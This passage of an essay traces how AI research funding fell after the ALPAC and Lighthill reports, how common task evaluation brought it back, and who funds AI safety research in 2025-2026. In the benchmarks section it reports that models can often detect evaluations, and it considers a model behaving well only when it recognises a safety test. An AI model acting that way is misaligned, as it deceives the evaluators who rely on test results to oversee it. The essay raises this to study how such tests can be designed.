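In his reply to Lam, Michie gave the opposite account. He asked what sickness Lighthill had been trying to cure. Michie's department had produced nearly 80 papers, books and theses between 1968 and 1973, and the Council's panel of computer professionals had recommended more support for the subject in 1972. Instead, the project to build the Freddy robot ended in February 1973, and trained people went abroad because they had no money to stay.

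Both men were defending their own conduct. Bundy, who had less at stake, agrees with Lighthill about the quarrels but credits the petitions with the settlement. He also says the department shrank from six permanent staff to four after the Lighthill report. But his six include Meltzer, who retired in 1977, and Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, the two theorists who moved to computer science. Their departures would have left three, so the university must have appointed at least one new person. Lighthill's report may explain why the university did not fill the other posts.

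### Who left, and why

Michie wrote that most of the scientists who lost their livelihoods found places overseas, and that the most gifted were the most likely to go. He did not name any of them. The table lists the best-known people who left Edinburgh's AI groups in the 1970s.

| Researcher | Destination | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Gregory | Bristol, 1970 | Had Medical Research Council money for a laboratory of his own |
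| Robert Boyer | Stanford Research Institute, 1973 | An American on a research post |
| J Strother Moore | Xerox in California, 1973 | An American who had just finished his doctorate |
| Patrick Hayes | Essex, early 1970s | Stayed in Britain until about 1981, then moved to Rochester, New York |
| Christopher Longuet-Higgins | Sussex, 1974 | Had fallen out with Michie |
| Robert Kowalski | Imperial College London, mid-1970s | Stayed in Britain |
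| Harry Barrow | Stanford Research Institute, by 1975 | Had worked on Freddy |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Sussex, then San Diego in 1978 | Found little support in Britain for work on neural networks |

Barrow fits Michie's description best. He had been central to the robot project, and he was in California within about two years of its end. Gregory left before the Council approached Lighthill. Boyer and Moore might well have gone home anyway, though better prospects in Edinburgh could have kept them. They had started work there on a program that proves theorems by mathematical induction. It still exists under the name ACL2, so the field kept the work even though Britain lost it. Longuet-Higgins had a Royal Society professorship that paid him until 1988 wherever he worked. Bushell thinks Longuet-Higgins's refusal to defend the department against Lighthill probably hastened his move.

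Hinton's case is harder to judge. He had trouble finding support for neural networks, but they were out of favour in most countries, and Lighthill had not singled them out for criticism. The careers of the famous researchers are therefore only weak evidence of a mass exodus, but Michie may have been right about junior researchers whom nobody has traced.

Some researchers left AI but stayed in Edinburgh. Stephen Salter, who designed Freddy's hardware, became famous for generating power from sea waves. Austin Tate, who worked on programs that plan a sequence of actions, told interviewers from the University of Edinburgh (2024) that AI had five or six years with little investment, and that Lighthill deserved much of the blame. Yet Tate's group had won a further grant for his work and he turned it down, which suggests that a bad reputation can make people leave a field even when it has money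 for them. He joined the regional computing centre, where he learned to run commercial software projects, and returned to AI in the early 1980s, when companies had begun to pay for it.

### Machine translation finds other customers

Hutchins (2001) writes in *Machine translation over fifty years* that American research on machine translation virtually ended for more than a decade. But the American government kept using machine translation. Peter Toma had left the Georgetown project in 1962 and founded a company, Computer Concepts, whose output was among the four samples that ALPAC printed to show how poor unedited translation was. He later developed SYSTRAN. The Air Force, whose translation service ALPAC had criticised as slow and expensive in 1966, installed it in 1970. The Air Force was now buying a working product rather than research, so a paying user could sustain the technology while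 university projects closed.

The European Commission began using SYSTRAN in 1976, at first to translate from English into French. Its need for translation was growing quickly. English and Danish had become official languages in 1973, which raised the number of official languages from four to six and the number of possible translation directions from 12 to 30. People edited SYSTRAN's output before anyone relied on it. ALPAC had objected to such editing, but a buyer with more documents than its translators could handle had no reason to share that objection.

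Canada had a similar need, because its federal government worked in English and French. A group at the University of Montreal built METEO, which began translating weather forecasts for the public service in 1976. Forecasts are unusually easy to translate because they use a small vocabulary, repeat the same few sentence patterns and rarely contain ambiguous words. There were also a great many of them, and human translators found them dull. The Montreal group then tried aircraft maintenance manuals, which are much more varied, and the government closed that project in 1981 because the results cost too much. Both outcomes were as Lighthill's rule about narrow subjects would have predicted.

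The Commission also funded Eurotra, a more ambitious project that began in 1978. Eurotra was supposed to analyse each sentence into an abstract representation of its structure and meaning, convert this into a representation for the target language, and generate a new sentence from that. Researchers could then write one analysis program for each language and keep the part specific to each language pair small. Lam compared the funding to a bet at long odds, with a modest chance of success but an enormous saving if it succeeded. The project trained many researchers but ended in the early 1990s without producing a system the Commission could use.

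Japan's government supported a large project at Kyoto University in the 1980s, and companies such as Sharp and NEC sold translation programs to exporters who needed manuals in English. A Japanese industry association published a survey of this work in 1989, organised as a response to ALPAC. Hutchins attributes the revival to a change in customers, from a few readers of Russian science in the 1960s who would put up with rough English to governments and companies that, by the late 1970s, needed ordinary documents in several languages.

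The method that eventually replaced most of these systems came from a corporate laboratory. In 1988 a group at IBM, most of whom had worked on speech recognition, published its first article on translation by statistics. They wrote no grammar. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability that someone would write the English sentence at all, which the program estimated from a large amount of English text. P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would turn that English sentence into the French one, which it estimated from texts in both languages. For example, suppose the French is *Il fait froid*. Word by word, "He makes cold" matches it better than "It is cold" does, so give the first a P(f | e) of 0.02 and the second only 0.005. But English writers almost never produce the first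 sentence. If its P(e) is one in a billion and that of "It is cold" is one in a million, the products are 0.00000000002 and 0.000000005, and the correct translation wins by a factor of 250. (These numbers are invented.)

IBM's bilingual text was the record of Canadian parliamentary debates, which existed in both languages for the same legal reason as the weather forecasts. Hutchins (2010), in *Machine Translation*, connects the turn to statistics with the growing supply of such text. The underlying idea was much older, since Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum had already drawn on codebreaking and information theory.

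The computers of 1966 probably did more than ALPAC to delay statistical translation, which took another twenty years to arrive. Text was expensive, but not impossibly so. By ALPAC's figures, typing Russian into a computer cost about $4 per 1,000 words, so ten million words would have cost $40,000, and the Air Force was already typing in roughly 25 million a year. But a statistical program also needs the matching translations in machine-readable form, and has to go through all the text many times to estimate which words correspond. No machine that a translation project could afford in 1966 was close to doing that.

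### Freddy after 1973

The robot Freddy outlived its project by seven years, although Michie wrote of its "axeing". Pat Ambler, a member of the team, records in *Robot memories* (2009) that Edinburgh replaced it in 1980 with an industrial robot arm made by the American firm Unimation. The group that used it was presumably small, since Howe does not count robotics among the department's main research.

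At its best, Freddy could assemble a toy ship and a toy car from a heap of wooden parts. The team first taught it the outline of each part in every position the part could rest in. Freddy then searched the table for these outlines with its cameras, picked out the parts it recognized, and pushed its hands through the remaining parts to separate them. Once it had all the parts, it assembled the toy by touch.

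Tate recalls that even before Lighthill's survey appeared, the Post Office had a contract with Robin Popplestone, one of the team, to study how a robot might move and stack parcels. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthill's view that robots had no practical use.

After 1973, Popplestone, Ambler and others turned to robot programming. An ordinary robot program lists the positions through which the arm must move. In their language, RAPT, a programmer could instead write that a hole in a block should line up with a peg, and the system worked out the positions from the geometry of the objects. Freddy's programs ran on a shared DEC-10 that the university's computing centre managed for the research council. So by then Edinburgh had the kind of American computer Michie wanted, and the council was still helping the robot group.

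RAPT was meant to make industrial robots easier to program, which Lighthill would have classed as automation. Edinburgh lost its attempt to combine sight, touch, planning and movement in one machine. Alvey money allowed the department to expand its robotics again after 1983, but by then well-funded laboratories in other countries had not built a general-purpose robot either. Britain probably lost a leading position in a difficult field because of the cut, but there is little reason to think that continued funding would have produced a working general-purpose robot.

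### Logic programming

Logic programming survived the 1970s almost undamaged. In Prolog, its best-known language, a program consists of facts and rules. A programmer might enter the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule that X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y who is the parent of Z. If someone then asks who Carol's grandparent is, the system finds Ann by searching for a proof, so the programmer doesn't need to write separate instructions for finding grandparents.

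The method came from the research on theorem proving that Lighthill considered a disappointment. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, trace it to a 1971 paper by Robert Kowalski and Donald Kuehner, who had found a more restricted way to search for proofs. An even narrower version became the basis of Prolog. These restrictions made the search predictable enough for a programmer to guide it by choosing the order of the rules, although they did not eliminate the combinatorial explosion.

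Kowalski worked out the idea of using logic as a programming language in discussions with Hayes at Edinburgh and Alain Colmerauer at Marseille. Colmerauer's group wrote the first Prolog in 1972. He had previously worked on machine translation in Montreal, where he devised the notation his former colleagues later used to write METEO. David Warren and others at Edinburgh then produced a fast, reliable version of Prolog for the DEC-10. Bundy used Prolog for his first funded project, MECHO, a program that solved school mechanics problems stated in English. So a British researcher could get a grant for work on language and reasoning in the years after Lighthill.

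This research was cheap because it needed people and a share of a computer, but no cameras or mechanical hands. It also had sponsors in more than one country, and people could want a better programming language without believing in artificial intelligence. Its most generous sponsor was the Japanese government, which chose logic programming as the basis of the Fifth Generation project in 1982. That support did the field's reputation as much harm as good. Lam reported that by 1988 most of the project's goals looked either much further away than planned or unattainable, and the project closed in the 1990s without producing the intelligent computers it had promised. Prolog survived, but with a much smaller following.

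### Neural networks

Neural network research declined for longer than logic programming or robotics, and no government review triggered the decline. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to tell simple patterns apart, with US Navy funding. Newspapers reported that such machines would one day walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical proofs about the limits of the simplest such networks.

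The best-known limitation takes a few lines to prove. A single artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total is greater than a threshold. Suppose a neuron with weights a and b and threshold t has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire when exactly one of them is 1.

- With both inputs at 0 the total is 0, and the neuron must stay silent, so t cannot be negative.
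- With one input at 1 it must fire, so a and b must each be greater than t.
- With both inputs at 1 it must stay silent, so a + b must not be greater than t.

But if a and b are each greater than t, and t is not negative, then a + b must be greater than t, so no choice of weights works.

A network with another layer of neurons between the inputs and the output can do this easily. But nobody had a good method for training such a network, because when it made a mistake, the researchers could not tell which of the inner connections to change.

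Some neural network researchers had already moved to other subjects before *Perceptrons* came out, and Minsky's approach to AI, which relied on symbols and rules, was attracting most of ARPA's money. The judgment of fellow researchers and competition for funds were therefore enough to push the field aside for more than a decade. This suggests that the ALPAC and Lighthill reports were not the only cause of the neglect that followed them.

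Lighthill was fairly favorable to this work, since he put computer models of the brain in category C. In 1969, for example, David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Longuet-Higgins at Edinburgh published a network that stored pairs of patterns. It works like a grid of input wires crossing output wires, with a switch at every crossing. To store a pair, the network closes the switches where an active input wire crosses an active output wire. When the same input arrives again, an output wire fires only if every active input reaches it through a closed switch. One grid can hold many pairs, but when too many switches are closed, the wrong output wires start to fire.

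Willshaw told University of Edinburgh interviewers that he is interested only in the brain and does not consider himself an AI researcher. Lighthill's categories favoured people like him over those who wanted to use networks to build a machine that could see, whether or not the brain worked the same way.

A few people continued the work on small sums from institutions with other purposes. Hinton, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Longuet-Higgins, worked with psychologists in San Diego and then at a Medical Research Council unit in Cambridge before moving to Carnegie Mellon in 1982. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima designed a layered network for recognising shapes at the research laboratories of NHK, the public broadcaster. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a solution to the training problem. It works backwards through the layers from the error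 at the output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then changes each one slightly to reduce the error.

This made neural networks popular again, and Lam noted in 1990 that Intel was selling a chip for them. Bell Laboratories, where ALPAC's chairman had worked, developed networks that banks used to read handwritten cheques. But interest fell again in the late 1990s, as other methods matched their results on the data then available. Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987, and Canadian research funds supported him through this second decline.

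The lasting recovery came in 2012, when Hinton and two students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. They had trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors made for video games. Training took about 500,000 trillion arithmetic operations. A computer doing a million operations a second, roughly the speed of a 1970s DEC-10, would have needed about 16,000 years, so no funding decision in 1969 or 1973 could have made up for the lack of computing power.

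### What kept a line of work alive

These lines survived mostly by finding support elsewhere or needing little of it, rather than by persuading a hostile funder to change its mind. SYSTRAN and METEO had customers with documents to translate. Siemens revived the Texas translation project, Japan took up Prolog, and Canada supported Hinton. IBM and Bell Laboratories could pay for research that no university review had approved. A handful of people with a borrowed computer could continue work on logic programming or neural networks. Lines of work that had none of these advantages may have disappeared without anyone writing their history, so the survivors make recovery look more likely than it was.

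Groups that survived usually did so by settling for less ambitious goals. Translation companies accepted that they needed human editors, and Edinburgh's robot group worked on instructions for factory machines. Researchers who kept to the original aim, as Michie did, had the hardest time.

Countries that kept funding the research offer the best test of whether the reviews held back the science. Europe and Japan had no equivalent of ALPAC and spent heavily on machine translation in the 1980s, but their grammar-based systems still needed human editors. More American funding for the same methods would probably have produced systems with the same limitation. The reviews did more damage to their own countries' standing in the field. According to Hutchins, Europe and Japan moved ahead while the US government took two decades to begin correcting the insularity that ALPAC had encouraged.

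Backpropagation is the best evidence for a real delay. The American researcher Paul Werbos described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but hardly anyone noticed for about ten years. Researchers could have tried it on small problems with the computers of the time and without a large dataset. A field with more people in it would probably have picked it up sooner, though neural networks would still not have become widely useful until there was enough data and computing power.

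## How funders came to demand measurable results

In 1969, three years after the ALPAC report, the committee's chairman, John Pierce, attacked speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* called "Whither Speech Recognition?" Pierce thought the researchers were wasting money. The letter's abstract, reprinted in slides on the field's history by the engineering society IEEE (2021), reads, "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous." In the letter itself Pierce added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

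Pierce's scientific argument was that people hear part of what is said and guess the rest from what they know, rather than recognising speech sound by sound. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition*, a Japanese article named after Pierce's letter, retells his example of a conversation on a noisy train that a native speaker can follow but a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine could take down ordinary English only if it had roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also complained that the researchers had learned nothing basic or certain, and were collecting experiences instead of doing experiments.

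ALPAC could only advise, but Pierce was a senior research manager at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had worked on recognising spoken digits since the 1950s. According to Furui, Pierce's verdict led the laboratory to stop its speech recognition research, which resumed some years later when Fumitada Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Other funders were less persuaded, and within two years ARPA had started the largest speech programme yet.

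### A thousand words in five years

Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, launched the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971. The National Research Council notes that he did so against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee under Pierce. By Roberts's account, Pierce told him it was impossible to make a computer understand speech.

Roberts at first wanted a system within three years that could handle 10,000 words from any number of speakers, in a noisy room and without delay. *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (Science Applications, Inc., 1975) records an account of what happened next by Bill Woods of Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), one of the contractors. A group of experts talked for a couple of days and told Roberts that they could not do it, but thought they had a good chance if he gave them five years and more reasonable objectives. The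 group, which included J. C. R. Licklider and the Carnegie Mellon AI pioneer Allen Newell, then wrote down numerical targets.

One of the resulting systems, Harpy, met them. Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon demonstrated it in September 1976.

| | Target from 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, all cooperative | Three men and two women |
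| Surroundings | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close microphone |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 training sentences |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Computer instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | About 28 million |

The programme had also tested Pierce's argument about guessing. Woods told the workshop about people who tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, pictures of the frequencies in a recording. From the spectrograms alone, they made errors about 25 percent of the time, even though they could hedge by naming several possibilities. When they could also search a vocabulary by computer and consider which words made sense together, they identified 96 percent of the words. Pierce was right that sound is not enough, but the experiment also suggested that a limited vocabulary and subject could supply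 much of the missing knowledge, at least for a human reader.

Harpy used this kind of knowledge in a very rigid form. Before anyone spoke, a program turned every sentence the system's grammar allowed into one large network of sounds. In a toy version, "please" might lead to "help" or "show", and each of those to "me" or "us", so every path is a permitted sentence. The full network had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to build. When someone spoke, Harpy worked through the sentence from beginning to end, scoring how well each path matched the sound so far and dropping any that fell too far behind the best one. This controlled the combinatorial explosion, and Harpy typically had to check only about 3 percent of the network.

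But Harpy could recognise only requests for documents, phrased in ways its builders had listed. Carnegie Mellon's other main system, Hearsay-II, was meant to respond sensibly even to sentences outside a fixed grammar. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that it ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy and made more errors. Harpy met the targets fairly, since they allowed an artificial grammar, but they rewarded the narrower design. Meeting them also did not show whether a machine could follow ordinary conversation, which Pierce had doubted.

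### Why the money still stopped

ARPA ended the programme in 1976 and did not pay for the second five years that Roberts had planned. The National Research Council blames a dispute over the tests, whose details nobody had settled at the start. BBN's system, for example, misunderstood 56 percent of its test sentences, about eleven times Harpy's rate, but BBN had chosen the harder task of answering questions about travel plans. Its grammar allowed an average of 196 next words at each point in a sentence, compared with 33 for Harpy. Nobody had agreed how to allow for such differences, and some people, including managers at ARPA, concluded that the whole programme had failed.

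Reddy thought it was one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. He was defending his own work, but the figures support him on Harpy.

The dispute cannot be the whole explanation, because ARPA was already short of money for speech before the final tests. In November 1975, ten months before Harpy's demonstration, programme manager Major Carlstrom told the workshop that funding was "reaching a very strained point". He expected ARPA's programme to end in another year and thought the agency would struggle to keep paying as much. In the *Allen Newell Interview* (1991), Newell discusses ARPA director George Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI research, particularly speech recognition. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device to show people.

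The research also had no obvious customer. The workshop's programme lists talks from the Army and the Federal Aviation Administration about recognising separate words, which was easier than understanding whole sentences and closer to practical use. The contractors had met the target, but by then the agency that set it had a different director and less interest in the result.

### Heilmeier's eight questions

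Heilmeier was director from late 1974 to the end of 1977, by his own account in *DARPA Director George Heilmeier* (2007). He is now best known for a list of questions that anyone proposing a research programme had to answer. Airman Magazine's *AF Chief Scientist* gives all eight, which amount to the following:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and where does that fall short?
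3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what will change if you succeed?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What mid-term and final "exams" will show whether you are succeeding?

The questions applied to all of the agency's research, and according to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* it still uses them to assess every proposed programme. Pierce had ended his letter with similar questions, suggesting that speech researchers ask themselves why they were in the field and what they could expect to accomplish. Heilmeier's questions were more useful to an official because he also asked what the work would cost, when it would be done and how the results would be tested.

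The speech programme would have done well on most of the questions. It would have been weak on the fourth, since no military user was waiting for the system, and on the eighth, since its contractors had a numerical target but no agreed exam. Basic research of the kind Stuart Sutherland had defended against Lighthill would have done much worse, because its researchers could hardly say how long it would take or what the final exam should be.

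### Everyone sits the same exam

DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, and this time it chose the test first. In this arrangement, which became known as common task evaluation, competing teams work on the same problem and a neutral body scores them all in the same way. In an abstract for the annual meeting of the American science society AAAS (2011), the linguist Mark Liberman dates it to 1987 and says that it began as an attempt to guard against fraud.

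Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, gives most of the credit to Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager. Church writes that Pierce's attacks on glamour and deceit caused a funding winter in speech and language, and that Wayne ended it with an idea that was "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He thinks no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. He probably blames Pierce too much for the gap in speech funding, since ARPA began its $15 million programme after Pierce's letter and the long gap came only after 1976. But officials had other reasons to be suspicious. During the AI boom of the early 1980s, some language researchers habitually declared the problems in their last proposal solved and asked for money to attack harder ones.

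A typical round went like this:

1. DARPA and the teams agreed on a task, such as transcribing sentences read aloud, and on how to score it.
2. Every team received the same recordings with correct transcripts, and used them to build and train its system.
3. The National Bureau of Standards, a government measurement laboratory, kept back other recordings that no team had heard.
4. On a fixed date, the teams ran their systems on these new recordings and sent in the output without having seen the correct answers.
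5. The Bureau scored all the output with one program.
6. The teams met to compare scores and explain their methods, and the next round began, often with a harder task.

The usual measure for speech was the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words the speaker said. S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out and I the number it added. Suppose the speaker says "do not open the valve" and the system prints "do not open a valve today". It replaced one word and added another, so its error rate is 2/5, or 40 percent.

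A computer can calculate this in moments once someone has typed the correct transcript. John Carroll's experiment for ALPAC used 36 raters, so nobody could have repeated it every time a programmer changed a line of code. Translation researchers got a comparable tool in 2002, when a group at IBM published BLEU, a formula that scores a machine translation by how many of its words and phrases also appear in human translations.

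*Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) describes how limited access to data held the field back until the Linguistic Data Consortium began sharing it in 1992.

### What a sceptic could check

With common task evaluation, a sceptical official had to believe only that the test was honest, not that computers would soon understand speech. The teams could not easily cheat because they never saw the answers in advance. A programme manager could graph the error rate from year to year and show it to whoever controlled the budget. If the error rate stopped falling, the agency could stop paying early, rather than fund the work for ten years as the sponsors of machine translation had done.

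Many researchers disliked the idea at first. Some compared it to being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. Some officials doubted that measurement would help if the technology was hopeless, which is a fair objection. A falling error rate proves that systems are improving at the test, but Pierce could still have questioned whether anyone needed them.

The researchers came to accept the tests because the tests helped them as well. Teams that had resented two official tests a year began testing themselves every hour. AAAS reports Liberman's view that the most important effects may have been to let newcomers in and speed up communication between scientists. A group could join without a DARPA grant, and many did. The National Research Council lists AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI among the participants alongside DARPA's contractors.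 A good idea from any of them could reach all the others within a year.

### The price of a score

The word error rate counts every word equally. If the system in the example had printed "do open the valve", it would have made one error in five words, a rate of 20 percent and half that of the harmless version. The earlier speech programme had counted misunderstood sentences instead. That is closer to what users care about, but someone has to decide what each sentence means. Funders who want frequent, cheap and indisputable scores will tend to choose the word error rate, though it is cruder, and their teams will then work on whatever lowers it.

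Systems also did much worse on the sponsors' own material than on the standard tests. The training and test recordings usually came from the same collection, so a team could do well by fitting its system to that collection's speakers, microphones and topics. That fitting didn't help when real users talked about new topics in new places. DARPA's managers later tried to narrow the gap with tests on unfamiliar languages and subjects.

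Another drawback, according to the National Research Council, is that the range of approaches may have narrowed because every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques. This follows from the timetable, since a team with a test in a few months does best to copy last year's winner and improve it slightly. A really new method usually starts out worse.

This could have held back the statistical method that dominated speech recognition by the late 1980s. At Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s, James Baker built a system called Dragon that relied on probabilities and contained no rules of English grammar. Most AI researchers there thought this was the wrong approach. But the programme let contractors try very different designs, and Harpy borrowed heavily from Dragon. IBM and others developed the statistical approach further after ARPA's money ran out, and IBM researchers later applied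 it to translation.

But scores had also helped Dragon. It got 51 percent of sentences wrong on average, compared with 69 percent for the more conventional Hearsay-I, although it was 5 to 10 times slower. Those figures gave Baker's colleagues more reason to take an unfashionable idea seriously. Measurement seems to help outsiders if their method already works, and to hurt them if it needs several more years.

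Work that produces no score fares worst under common task evaluation. Some who had championed evaluation later complained that journals and conferences judged papers almost entirely by their numbers, and that a paper explaining why a method worked had become harder to publish than one that beat the record by a fraction of a percent. Common task evaluation brought funding back, but mostly for research that could improve a system by the next test, and much less for the kind of science ALPAC had recommended.

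### Scores for AI safety

Funders of AI safety research face a similar choice. They can pay for work that raises a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), or they can rely on experts to judge work that has no score. Safety is much harder to score than speech transcription. Two typists will mostly agree on the correct transcript of a recording, but people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, and there is no answer key for how a future system will behave with more power.

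In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then compared it with the same models' results on safety benchmarks. On many of these benchmarks, more capable models did better. A funder who rewarded progress on such a benchmark could end up paying for larger models that would have been built anyway. The benchmark may still have some value, since a more capable model may be safer in some respects, but the score is a poor way to judge what safety researchers have contributed.

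A broader review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), found problems with how researchers build benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 benchmarks for language models and asked whether each one measured what its makers said it did. Many set out to measure something abstract, such as harmlessness or reasoning, without defining it precisely enough to test. Only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, even though Carroll had used such tests for ALPAC in 1966.

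Modern AI systems can also often detect that they are being tested, a difficulty DARPA never had with speech. Blind scoring only had to hide the answers from the researchers, because a speech recogniser cannot detect a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. Given a random example of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the real test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human comparison group.

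The experiment showed that models could recognise tests, but not that they behaved better in them. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests, and if a model behaved well only because it recognised a safety test, its good score would be very weak evidence that it was safe. A funder who wants to copy DARPA's method for safety therefore has to pay for tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary use, and keep the answers from the people who built the model.

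## Who pays for AI safety research now, and what would cut it

Three American agencies paid for machine translation in 1966, and one council paid for most British AI research in 1973, so a single review could affect most of a field's income. AI safety research has a wider range of funders and has grown very quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019 from effective altruists, who try to give where their money will do the most good. By 2025, companies, philanthropists, governments and universities were probably spending a total of more than $1 billion a year. They have different reasons for paying, so the effect of a hype correction depends on which expectations fall.

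### Three kinds of correction

Investors can mark down AI companies without changing their minds about the technology. Share prices can fall because interest rates rise or a rival charges less, even while AI systems keep improving. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public at $83 a share in November 2026. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 19 November, but were trading below $83 five days later (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). Even the strong first day had not revived investors' enthusiasm for the sector, according to Reuters (2026, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*).

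People can also come to expect less of the technology itself, as readers of the ALPAC and Lighthill reports did. This would probably lower share prices too, but it would also influence people who own no AI shares, such as officials and donors who pay for safety research because they think AI may soon be very powerful.

People could also stop believing the warnings about risk while still expecting AI to be powerful and profitable. This might happen if several predicted dangers failed to appear on time, just as Dostert's translating computers didn't arrive when he predicted. Donors who give to prevent a catastrophe could then lose interest even as the industry thrived and share prices rose.

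The table shows who controls the main sources of money and which correction threatens each most. The last two columns are judgments.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Who can cut it | How soon | Most exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' own teams | Sales and investors | Executives | Weeks | Lower valuations |
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | The couple and their grantmakers | Weeks for new grants, years for existing ones | Lower expectations of AI, or disbelief in the warnings |
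| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Its board | Months | Lower valuations |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | The Schmidts | The next call for proposals | Lower expectations of AI |
| Holders of Anthropic shares | The shares | Each holder | At once, for money not yet given | Lower valuations |
| British government bodies | Taxes, with company money in joint funds | Ministers | One to three years | Disbelief in the warnings |
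| American government bodies | Taxes | Congress and the administration | A year or less | Disbelief in the warnings |
| EU AI Office | The EU budget | EU governments and the European Parliament | Several years | Disbelief in the warnings |

### Inside the companies

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page by the EA Crux Project, roughly estimates the leading companies' internal safety spending at $400 million to $700 million in 2025. The figure depends on what counts as safety. For instance, it includes training models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes a model less likely to give harmful advice but also a better product.

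That overlap protects part of the money. A company that sells AI to banks and hospitals has to test its models and monitor their use, whatever its executives think about long-term risk. Research on systems that do not exist yet is much easier to postpone. In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a new team to work on controlling future superintelligent systems and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, in the middle of the boom. So a company can drop this kind of research even without a hype correction, and outsiders have little say in the decision.

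A fall in valuations would add to the pressure, because AI companies have promised to spend enormous sums on computing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, based on the filing Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling its shares. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. At that rate the leases would equal almost thirteen years of revenue, although revenue had grown more than thirteenfold in a year. If growth slowed and investors became reluctant to invest more, Anthropic could not easily get out of the leases, so it would have to cut spending on staff and research. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also expects the pressure for profits to test the company's commitment to putting humanity's benefit first.

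But a company keeps the money it has already raised even if its shares fall. Anthropic's offering brought in a record $81.3 billion, so a bad month for its shares should not affect the next month's research budget. A long slump would matter more, especially to a company that still needed to raise money.

### One very large donor

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of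 2025.

The table shows the main philanthropic funders, using figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is itself a small funder, and many of its figures are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
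| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure because Manifund included a second fund, for catastrophic risks in general. The totals also count some money twice, since a few of these organisations give to each other.

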